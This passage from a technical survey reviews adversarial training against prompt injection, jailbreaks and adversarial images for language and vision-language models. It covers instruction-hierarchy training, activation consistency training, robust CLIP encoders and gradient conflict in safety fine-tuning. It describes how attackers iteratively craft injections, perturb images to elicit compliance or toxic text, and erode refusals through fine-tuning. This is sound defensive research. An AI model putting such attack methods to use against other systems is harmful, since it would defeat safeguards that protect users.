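The complete method also held up well against the search attacks. On the 40 hard tasks, the stronger search succeeded 92.5% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 10% of the time after training. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%, compared with 30% under SecOPD, a rival training method. In exchange, the agent finished 90% of the users' tasks under attack instead of 97.5%. He and colleagues wrote the attacks with a model of only 4 billion weights and did not train a new attacker against the finished agent. They also collected attacks only once,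 against the original model, so those attacks could not expose any weaknesses introduced by the training.

### Simple tasks with scripted checks

When another language model judges success, the attacker and the defender can both exploit its mistakes. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks that a short script can check. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions from the system message down through the application's developer, the user and the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with those above it.

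In a typical task, a high-ranked message sets a rule for the defender, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word. An attacker model then writes a lower-ranked message to make the defender break the rule. Within a fixed budget, the attacker tests drafts on the current defender and uses the script's verdicts to revise them. The attacker's weights stay frozen, but its attacks become harder because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving.

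A model could protect a PIN by refusing every request, so the dataset also includes tasks where refusing counts as failure. Some require a particular word or output format. Others are harmless requests that the attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. The tasks are easy so that failures reflect the conflict between instructions rather than a lack of skill.

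The team at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, mixed with a small set of general ones. The main results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public injection test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks broken by human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
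| Mathematics problems (AIME 2024) | 93% | 94% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training on these simple tasks also improved robustness to realistic prompt injections, without reducing knowledge or reasoning performance. The two conversational measures fell slightly, as with CAT.

In an ablation, removing the harmless requests raised average robustness slightly, to 95.7%, but lowered the score on over-refusal tests from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in difficult safety conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. The ablation varied the tasks but not the attacker, so it does not show how much renewing the attacks contributed.

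The internal injection test used fixed attacks, so the perfect score on it is weak evidence of robustness to attackers who adapt. The human attackers, 127 paid workers, could adapt. They shared a bounty, usually $510, for breaking each combination of system and task type. They made more attempts against the trained model, about 52 per task instead of 33, and still broke roughly one task in nine. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually throughout the run.

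### Keeping the internal state unchanged under attack

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and attackers can try to steer that reasoning towards compliance. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, act on the model's state just before the reasoning begins. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an attack. It minimises

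$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the hidden activation of the model in training and $h_{\theta_0}$ that of the original model, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. These are usually about six markers that close the user's message and open the model's turn. If the activations at these markers match, the model should respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain one. ACT therefore depends on the original model refusing the plain request. A second term keeps activations on ordinary prompts close to their original values.

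ACT trains on attacks from a fixed set of prompts, so it isn't adversarial training in the full sense. Shah and colleagues used learned attackers only after this training, to test the defended models, and trained a new attacker with GRPO against each one. They compared ACT with BCT (bias-augmented consistency training), which trains the model to reproduce its whole answer to the clean prompt, including the reasoning. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one of several attack attempts succeeded.

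| Model | Jailbreak: undefended | BCT | ACT | Injection: undefended | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15.3% | 0% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

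ACT resisted the trained jailbreak attacker well on three models, even though it had trained on only about 100 jailbreak pairs per model. It did much worse against the trained injection attacker. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections in the same benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time against ACT and 2.5% against BCT. The trained attacker had eight tries per case, which explains some of the gap between fixed and trained injections, but both defences would have looked nearly perfect if tested only with fixed attacks.

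ACT may have protected better against jailbreaks than against injections partly because its training jailbreaks were more varied. PAIR generated the jailbreaks, so their disguises varied from request to request, while the training injections followed two formats. Refusing a jailbreak may also be easier than ignoring an injection and carrying on with the task. Shah and colleagues did not test either explanation.

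One experiment tested whether ACT's refusals depend on the model's reasoning. It replaced each defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while most of those trained with BCT followed the planted reasoning. This supports the idea that ACT determines the refusal before the reasoning starts.

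In the jailbreak experiments, ACT usually reduced general knowledge more than BCT did. The MMLU score of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83.1% to 75.2% with ACT and to 80.7% with BCT. MMLU may again understate the loss of helpfulness. The injection tests used single messages, and Shah and colleagues leave agents to future work.

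## Training experiments on vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text, which gives attackers a second input to manipulate. Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a set of vectors, a connector converts these vectors into the format of token embeddings, and a language model processes the result together with the user's text. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of the experiments below, connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B.

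CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together on a very large number of captioned pictures, so that the embedding of a picture points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its caption. CLIP can therefore do zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures into classes it was never trained to label. It compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" and picks the closest text.

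A picture of 336 by 336 pixels contains 338,688 colour values, and an attacker can shift each one slightly. PGD works on these values just as it does for a classifier, except that the loss comes from the probability of a whole sentence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the attack as

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, v+\delta,\, x\big)$$

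where $v$ is the picture, $x$ the user's text, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of a correct answer. A targeted attacker instead raises the probability of a sentence of their own choice, such as a link to a website.

An attacker can submit an altered image, unlike the shifted token embeddings in CAT. The encoder then turns the image into altered vectors at the language model's input.

### Seeing correctly and refusing

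One of the two aims a defence for a VLM can have is to make the model answer correctly about an altered picture. This resembles defending an image classifier, where the alterations are also limited to small perturbations. Researchers test it with question answering and captioning. They score captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people. Good models score above 100 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

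The other aim is to make the model refuse a harmful request even when the attacker adds a picture optimised to make it comply. As with written jailbreaks, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Achieving the first aim does not guarantee the second, because a model that encodes an attacked picture exactly as it encodes the original will still comply with the request if it would have done so with the original picture.

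### TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial training of a whole VLM takes a lot of computation, so most researchers fine-tune only the image encoder. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022, and Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE in 2024. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, give the losses of both. Leaving out a scaling constant, TeCoA solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,k)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f_\theta(v+\delta),\, g(c_k))}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(f_\theta(v+\delta),\, g(c_j))}}\Big]$$

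Here $f_\theta$ is the image encoder being trained, $g$ is CLIP's text encoder, $c_j$ is the text "a photo of a" followed by the name of class $j$, and $k$ is the correct class. This is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, with embedded class names in place of numbered labels.

FARE uses no labels or text:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\lVert f_\theta(v+\delta) - f_{\theta_0}(v)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

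The target $f_{\theta_0}(v)$ is the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. The attacker moves the new encoder's output as far from this target as possible, and training reduces that distance.

This one term protects clean pictures as well as attacked ones, because leaving the picture unchanged is one of the attacks it covers. If the output under the worst attack is within $r$ of the target, the output for the clean picture is too. The connector and the language model receive only the encoder's output, so their input is nearly the same as the vectors they were trained on. A developer can therefore put FARE's encoder into a finished VLM without retraining anything else.

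There is less reason to expect this to work with TeCoA. Its loss is low whenever the embedding of the attacked image is closer to the correct class name than to the others. Details that class names leave out, such as colour, position or printed words, can therefore change in the embedding without raising the loss, and the language model was not trained on embeddings altered in this way.

### Both encoders in LLaVA

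Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, compared the two methods under equal conditions. They trained each encoder on COCO against ten-step PGD at a radius of 4/255, then put it into LLaVA without further training. Captioning scores are averages over two datasets, and question-answering scores over four. The last row shows results for DAFT, their own method.

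| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

FARE beat TeCoA in every column, on both clean and attacked pictures. The comparison probably overstates FARE's advantage somewhat, because TeCoA learns from class names and COCO has only 80 object categories. ImageNet, for which Mao and colleagues designed TeCoA, has 1,000.

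The loss of accuracy on clean pictures varied by task. On general questions about photographs, FARE's encoder lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 76.7% to 67.6%. On TextVQA, where the model must read words in the picture, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 26.4% with FARE and to 17.0% with TeCoA. Letters consist of fine detail, which a small perturbation can most easily imitate or erase.

### Captions in place of class names

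A caption describes much more of a picture than a class name does. Waseda and colleagues therefore keep FARE's distance term and add a second term that rewards the encoder for matching an attacked picture to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch. Another VLM writes the captions, which are about 50 words long. They used this method, QT-AFT, to train a smaller version of CLIP on ImageNet. The table shows zero-shot classification results on ImageNet and 16 other datasets, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

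| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE's term plus class names | 58.0% | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| QT-AFT | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Training on class names helps with the classes in the training set but does little on other datasets. Training on captions helps mainly on other datasets, which matters more for a VLM because its users ask about all kinds of things. The wording of the captions also had some effect. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average accuracy under attack on the other datasets to 24.3%, and putting the words in random order lowered it to 24.0%.

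On a larger CLIP encoder, the size that LLaVA uses, QT-AFT's average attacked accuracy over 12 datasets was 24.7%, slightly below FARE's 25.5%. FARE's lead comes from one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer. FARE's encoder scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, as an encoder would if it gave the same answer for every sample. Without PCAM, the averages are 24.3% for QT-AFT and 23.5% for FARE. The gain from captions is still much smaller than on the smaller encoder, and these tests cover classification, not captioning or conversation.

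DAFT also uses captions, and Wang and colleagues did test it in LLaVA. Its loss is

$$\max\big(s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{own}} + 0.2,\; 0\big) \;+\; 0.5\,\big\lVert f_\theta(v+\delta) - f_{\theta_0}(v)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the cosine similarity between the attacked picture and its own caption, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is its similarity to the closest other caption in the batch. If these are 0.25 and 0.15, the first term is 0.10, and it reaches zero only when the picture's own caption leads by 0.2.

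Most of DAFT's robustness comes from the distance term, which it shares with FARE. At 2/255, the caption term alone gave a captioning score of 30.1, the distance term alone gave 39.2, and the two together gave 41.5. Robustness also depends heavily on the choice of competing caption. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar caption instead of the most similar one, the score fell to 6.7, close to that of the original CLIP. The least similar caption is so easy to distinguish from the correct one that the encoder has little left to learn.

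Under attack, DAFT beats FARE by about two CIDEr points and one point of accuracy, but it scores lower by similar amounts on clean images. The two methods may be neighbouring points on the same trade-off curve between clean and robust performance. DAFT's lead also depends on the weight given to the distance term, since other weights gave captioning scores as low as 38.3, below FARE's.

### Robustness in the first layers

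FARE changes every layer of the encoder, and some of those changes may reduce accuracy without adding protection. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for such changes by copying the layers of a FARE encoder into the original CLIP one after another, starting from the input. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, the original CLIP had no robustness to AutoAttack at 4/255. Copying only the first layer, which splits the image into patches and embeds them, raised accuracy under attack to 55.0%. Adding the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

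The copied layers act like a filter. FARE's first layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail than CLIP's does, and the output of its first attention block depends little on the picture. Nie and colleagues compared the block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random pictures, and the average similarity was 0.95, against 0.37 in CLIP. On flower photographs, which were not in FARE's training data, copying the deeper layers lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Their explanation is that these layers combine visual features into meaning, and that fine-tuning on ImageNet narrows what the layers can recognise.

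However, the paper's scores under attack look too high. Its TeCoA encoder averaged 49.6% on clean pictures, 48.7% under PGD at 1/255 and 48.4% at 4/255. Quadrupling the maximum perturbation should lower the score far more than that, so the attack probably missed many harmful perturbations. This could distort the finding about layers as well as the overall scores, because a blurring first layer may stop a weak attack but not a strong one.

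The same doubt applies to R-Adapt, the defence that Nie and colleagues built on this finding. R-Adapt leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the picture slightly and either mixes a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention block or replaces that output entirely. They report that a version that learns the pattern from 2,000 attacked pictures has an average accuracy of 57.2% under attack and 67.0% on clean pictures, compared with 52.8% and 56.2% for FARE. A defence this simple would be very useful if it held up, but many simple defences for image classifiers have failed against better attacks.

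### Encoders trained adversarially from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet or COCO uses far less varied data than CLIP's original training did. Malik and colleagues instead took encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from scratch on pictures and captions collected from the web. These encoders produce different embeddings from CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues could not swap them directly into LLaVA and had to repeat its normal training for each one. The first stage trains the connector on pictures with captions, and the second, instruction tuning, trains the connector and the language model on conversations about pictures.

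Retraining LLaVA for every candidate encoder would be slow, so the researchers first ran a quicker check. They learned a single linear map from each encoder's embeddings to CLIP's and tested how well the mapped embeddings classified attacked images. Encoders with web-scale adversarial training did well, and those with adversarial training on ImageNet alone did poorly. The encoders ranked in the same order when tested in LLaVA.

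The evaluation used two attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first runs 100 steps against one correct caption or answer, but making that one improbable may not affect the picture's other correct captions. The second, stronger attack targets several correct answers in turn, then tries again on the pictures where it failed. The table includes a version of the model with adversarial instruction tuning, in which the second stage of training uses attacked pictures. AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder trained on web data and is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

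| Image encoder | Adversarial instruction tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, first attack | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, clean | Questions, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 1.8 | under 1 | 36.6% | under 1% |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | No | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
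| AdvXLCLIP-L | Yes | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The web-trained encoder did better than FARE's on clean pictures and scored three times as high on captioning under the stronger attack. This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, and because both scores rose, it cannot have come from trading clean performance for robustness. FARE's score fell from 39.0 to 13.0 when the attack improved, so tests with a single caption can overstate how robust a weak defence is.

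More training of the language model does not explain the difference. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of LLaVA's language model around FARE's encoder, instead of using LoRA. The model's clean score on COCO rose from 108.7 to 117.3, but its score under the stronger attack stayed at about 18. AdvXLCLIP-L reached 53.1 under that attack with LoRA.

Comparing two larger encoders suggests that the kind of training data matters as well as the amount. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H had the same web-scale adversarial training, but AdvXL-H was then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. This step lowered the clean COCO score from 122.7 to 106.3, the COCO score under the stronger attack from 57.2 to 43.9, and TextVQA accuracy from 42.3% to 21.0%. Training on class names seems to do the same harm here as in TeCoA, by allowing the encoder to lose information that the names do not cover.

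### Adversarial training of the whole model

Adversarial instruction tuning applies the min-max objective to the VLM's own loss. For each example, a three-step PGD attack at 4/255 alters the image to make the correct answer less likely. Training then updates the connector and the language model to give the correct answer for the altered image, while the image encoder stays frozen.

With the original CLIP encoder, this training nearly halved the captioning score on clean pictures and brought no robustness. Malik and colleagues note that another group found the same failure at about the same time. This is probably because an attack on CLIP can replace almost all the information about the picture in the embedding. The language model then has to produce the right caption from vectors that describe something else, and can best do so by relying less on the picture. Small digit classifiers trained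 against PGD similarly learned to predict one class for every image.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the vectors still carry information under attack. The training helped a little, but nearly all of the model's robustness comes from the encoder. Under the stronger attack, the training raised CIDEr by 1.9 points and question-answering accuracy by 4.3 points. On clean pictures, it lowered them by 4.0 and 2.5 points. For captioning, the gain doesn't justify the loss unless attacks are common.

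Updating the encoder during the same stage lowered the captioning score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean performance rose slightly. A short run of training with three-step attacks on conversation data apparently undid some of the robustness gained from much longer training. Using attacked pictures in the first stage of LLaVA's training as well made little difference, as did using five attack steps instead of three.

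Some VLMs have more than one image encoder. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA gained little robustness when they kept CLIP for its accuracy and added AdvXL-G, another large robust encoder. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 on COCO with AdvXL-G alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone and 18.1 with both. The language model receives vectors from both encoders, and corrupting one set is enough to corrupt its output. Pairs of robust encoders did about as well as the better of the two only when neither was weak.

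An attack on one encoder often fails on another, so testing a model only with attacks made against a different encoder can overstate its robustness. Images altered to fool LLaVA with CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA with FARE, which still scored 117.4 on COCO at 4/255. Images altered against FARE itself lowered the score to 35.4.

Adding random noise to input images is a defence that takes less computation than adversarial training. It raised the unprotected LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues say that the noise does not protect against attackers who fully know the defence, so they recommend it only where the attacker cannot see how the system processes its inputs.

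### Clean performance and the radius

The attack radius used in training affects clean performance. Nearly all the fine-tuned encoders above were trained at a radius of 4/255, so they do not show how clean performance falls as the radius grows. Nie and colleagues varied the radius for R-Adapt in LLaVA and tested the model with an attack at 16/255 that tries to make it misidentify one object.

| Training radius | Object named correctly in caption, clean | Same, attacked | Questions answered correctly, clean | Same, attacked |
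|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 21.3% | 100% | 22.6% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 38.7% | 100% | 36.3% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 64.3% | 98.7% | 61.9% |
| 16/255 | 99.3% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 79.4% |

Adversarial training appeared to have a negligible effect on clean accuracy in an easy test. The undefended model got every clean picture right, and recognising one prominent object requires much less detail than reading a sign. In image classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly, a larger training radius lowered clean accuracy markedly.

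A trained model's protection weakens as the radius of the test attack grows. FARE's captioning score fell by 55% and AdvXLCLIP-L's by 33% from clean pictures to the first attack at 8/255. Adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 still helped against attacks at 8/255, so its benefit extends beyond the training radius.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse in ways that standard tests of clean performance don't measure. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, the original LLaVA scored 86.4. The version with FARE's encoder scored 77.1, and the AdvXLCLIP-L version scored 83.4, or 84.8 after adversarial instruction tuning. LLaVA is therefore noticeably more likely to report absent objects or miss present ones when it uses FARE's encoder.

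Bad weather is a larger problem for the robust encoders. Malik and colleagues simulated fog at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and the worst, the COCO score fell by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. When they reduced the contrast instead, the drops were 31%, 94% and 95%. The robust encoders did better than CLIP with image compression, and AdvXLCLIP-L also did slightly better with random noise. Adversarial training may teach an encoder to ignore small differences between pixels. That would help with noise, which adds small irrelevant differences, but hurt in fog, which makes the relevant differences smaller. A developer who wants a robust VLM for use outdoors would need to test its performance in bad weather separately.

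### Harmful requests with an attacked picture

Malik and colleagues also tested whether robust encoders stop adversarial images from making a model produce harmful text. They paired these images with about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic language and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic replies. None of the encoders had been trained against such attacks.

| Image encoder | Toxic replies, 16/255 | Toxic replies, 64/255 | Toxic replies, 128/255 |
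|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

The web-trained encoder cut the number of toxic replies by 62% at 16/255, 46% at 64/255 and 50% at 128/255. FARE's encoder also reduced toxic replies at the two smaller radii, but at 128/255 the model gave more of them than with no defence. A change of 128/255 is plainly visible, and none of these encoders was trained against changes nearly that large. An attacker who only wants a harmful answer doesn't need to hide the change, so the largest radius is the most relevant.

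The counts cover only attacked pictures, so some of the remaining toxic replies may come from the prompts rather than the pictures. The test also covers offensive language but not dangerous instructions or over-refusal. Robust encoders should cause little over-refusal directly, because their training includes no refusals, but a model that misreads ordinary pictures can be unhelpful in other ways.

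### Attacks written as text

A robust image encoder does not protect against text-only jailbreaks. FARE replaces the image encoder but leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the model responds to text-only prompts exactly as before. A GCG suffix or role-play prompt that worked on the original VLM will also work on the protected one.

Adversarial instruction tuning changes the language model, but its attacks alter only images, and it trains the model to give ordinary captions and replies. The loss doesn't reward refusing harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect this training to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

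An attacker can also print a harmful request or an injected instruction in clear letters in an image. This is a clean image rather than a small perturbation of another one, and a good encoder should read it correctly. FARE's poor score on TextVQA suggests that it might make such an attack harder, but only by making the model worse at reading all text.

Protecting both inputs would require an attacker in training who can change both. With $\mathcal{A}(x)$ as the set of rewritten requests, the safety part of the objective would become

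$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,v)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x),\;\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{safety}}\big(\theta;\, \tilde{x},\, v+\delta\big)\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{safety}}$ combines the toward and away losses used for text-only models. The two searches help each other, because a picture that makes the model slightly more compliant can turn a failed rewording into a successful one. The utility data would then have to include attacked pictures with harmless questions. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse whenever a picture looks noisy, much as the R2D2 model learned to refuse requests that ended in gibberish. The experiments with CLIP suggest a further condition, which is that the encoder should already be robust before this training begins.

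## Measurements of gradients and stability during training

Most of the adversarially trained models in the experiments above became somewhat less helpful, but test scores for a finished model do not show why. One possible cause is gradient conflict, in which the safety and utility losses push the weights in opposing directions. Researchers can look for it by computing the two gradients separately during training and comparing them. Several groups have done this for language models, but they studied ordinary safety training alongside fine-tuning, without an attacker searching for failures at each update, so their results are indirect evidence about adversarial training. Adversarial runs have also had their own problems, such as losses with no lower bound, which can reduce helpfulness even when the two gradients do not conflict.

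### A worked example of gradient conflict

Two objectives conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative, so that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. Suppose a model has two weights, a utility gradient $u = (3, 1)$ and an adversarial gradient $a = (-2, 1)$. The inner product is $3 \times (-2) + 1 \times 1 = -5$, and dividing by the lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them:

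$$\cos(u, a) = \frac{-5}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx -0.71$$

A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

A small step against a vector $v$ lowers the utility loss by about $u \cdot v$ times the step size and the adversarial loss by about $a \cdot v$ times the step size. The table gives these two products for several choices of $v$.

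| Update | $v$ | Utility progress | Adversarial progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility gradient alone | (3, 1) | 10 | −5 |
| Adversarial gradient alone | (−2, 1) | −5 | 5 |
| Sum of the two | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Sum after correcting the utility gradient | (−1, 3) | 0 | 5 |
| Sum after correcting the adversarial gradient | (2.5, 2.5) | 10 | −2.5 |
| Sum after correcting both | (0.5, 3.5) | 5 | 2.5 |

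Ordinary training follows the sum of the two gradients, which here reduces progress on utility from 10 to 5 and on the adversarial loss from 5 to 0.

The corrections in the last three rows are a form of gradient surgery, which removes from one gradient the part that opposes the other. For the utility gradient, the formula is

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a = (3, 1) + (-2, 1) = (1, 2)$$

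and $u'$ is at right angles to $a$. Adding $a$ back gives the update $(-1, 3)$, which makes full progress on the adversarial loss and none on utility. Correcting the adversarial gradient instead favours utility, and the adversarial loss then rises. Correcting only one gradient therefore chooses a winner and does not remove the conflict. Correcting both allows some progress on each loss, but still only half of what each gradient would achieve alone.

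The cosine leaves out the lengths of the gradients, which also affect how much each loss falls. If the two gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.16, a small gradient-descent step on the summed loss lowers each loss 16% less than a step on that loss alone would. If the utility gradient is ten times as long, the reduction in utility loss is only 1.6% smaller, but the safety loss rises. Such an imbalance is probably common, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests has a low safety loss and a short safety gradient.

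### Cosines between safety and task gradients

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data have a practical reason to study gradient conflict, because a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured the cosine between the gradient from the customer's data and the gradient from a small set of safety examples. They varied the share of harmful examples in the customer's data:

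| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

By this measure, harmless data do not conflict with safety training, but conflict grows steadily as harmful examples replace harmless ones. Even with entirely harmful data, the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

A model can lose much of its safety even when the cosine is only slightly negative. SafeInstr, a common defence, mixes safety examples into the customer's data. The resulting model gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of harmful prompts with 5% harmful data, and to 37.5% with 25% harmful data, where the cosine is only −0.05. A difference in gradient length and the accumulation of small effects over many updates could each explain part of this.

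Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about harmless data. They tracked the cosine step by step while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and on code. It fluctuated around zero and was often negative, which they think explains why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. In a few cases it was positive, so those updates should have strengthened safety slightly.

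The two results could both hold, because the cosine can average near zero even when many steps conflict. For example, if it averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across steps, about a third of the steps conflict. The tasks also differed. Yi and colleagues used sentiment classification of film reviews by default, which requires only a one-word answer.

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report negative inner products in "a large fraction" of steps on the same film-review task, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their safety loss was more demanding because it also trained the model to refuse after the developer had switched off the neurons (individual hidden units) most involved in recognising harmful requests. They identified these neurons again every 200 updates. When they identified them only once, an attack that removes safety neurons succeeded 29% of the time instead of 4%.

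This is the closest of these experiments to adversarial training, because the training targets a weakness of the model and updates the target as the model changes. However, a simple classifier picks the neurons, and no attacker searches for the most damaging change. The measured gradient also combines refusal with the neurons on, refusal with them off, and a penalty for differences between the two, so it does not show which part causes the conflict.

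All of these cosines come from small batches, and random variation between batches pulls a cosine towards zero. If the random part of each gradient is three times as long as the stable part, a true cosine of −0.8 appears as −0.08. A useful baseline would be the cosine between two batches of the same kind, such as ordinary requests. If that baseline is only 0.1, a cosine of −0.05 between safety and utility gradients is a sizeable conflict.

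A negative cosine also does not predict how much safety a model will lose. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gradients for both mathematics and code mostly had a negative cosine with the safety gradient. But after five passes through the data, the attack success rate on Llama had risen from 1.5% to 7.6% with mathematics and to 28.5% with code. After 20 passes, it was 14.5% with mathematics and 45.0% with code.

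### How concentrated the safety gradient is

Zhang and colleagues also found that the safety gradient lies mostly in a few directions. They split each gradient into perpendicular components. In Llama, the ten largest held 85% of the safety gradient's squared length, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. The main directions computed from one safety example overlapped closely with those from a full batch, scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

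If the safety gradient is also concentrated in a few directions during adversarial training, safety and utility should conflict less than the cosines suggest, because a developer could protect those directions and leave the rest free for utility. But the safety examples ended in refusals, which tend to use the same words, and this alone could make their gradients similar. The gradient might be less concentrated if a method trains the model to give varied safe answers, or if its attacker keeps finding different weaknesses.

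### Loss of safety without strong conflict

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether avoiding gradient conflict is enough to preserve safety. They used two published methods to rank general instruction examples by how much their gradients conflict with safety, and picked the 100 with the least conflict. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on these examples and compared the result with fine-tuning on 100 random ones. The table gives attack success rates for the original model and for two versions with extra safety training.

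| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict, first ranking | 100 low-conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but they still raised the attack success rate above 50% every time. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but a model can lose much of its safety without strong conflict in the data. The paper's introduction rules out conflict as the primary cause, which these results do not establish. The low-conflict examples conflict less than others in the dataset but may still conflict somewhat. The rankings also use gradients computed before fine-tuning, and conflict can appear later.

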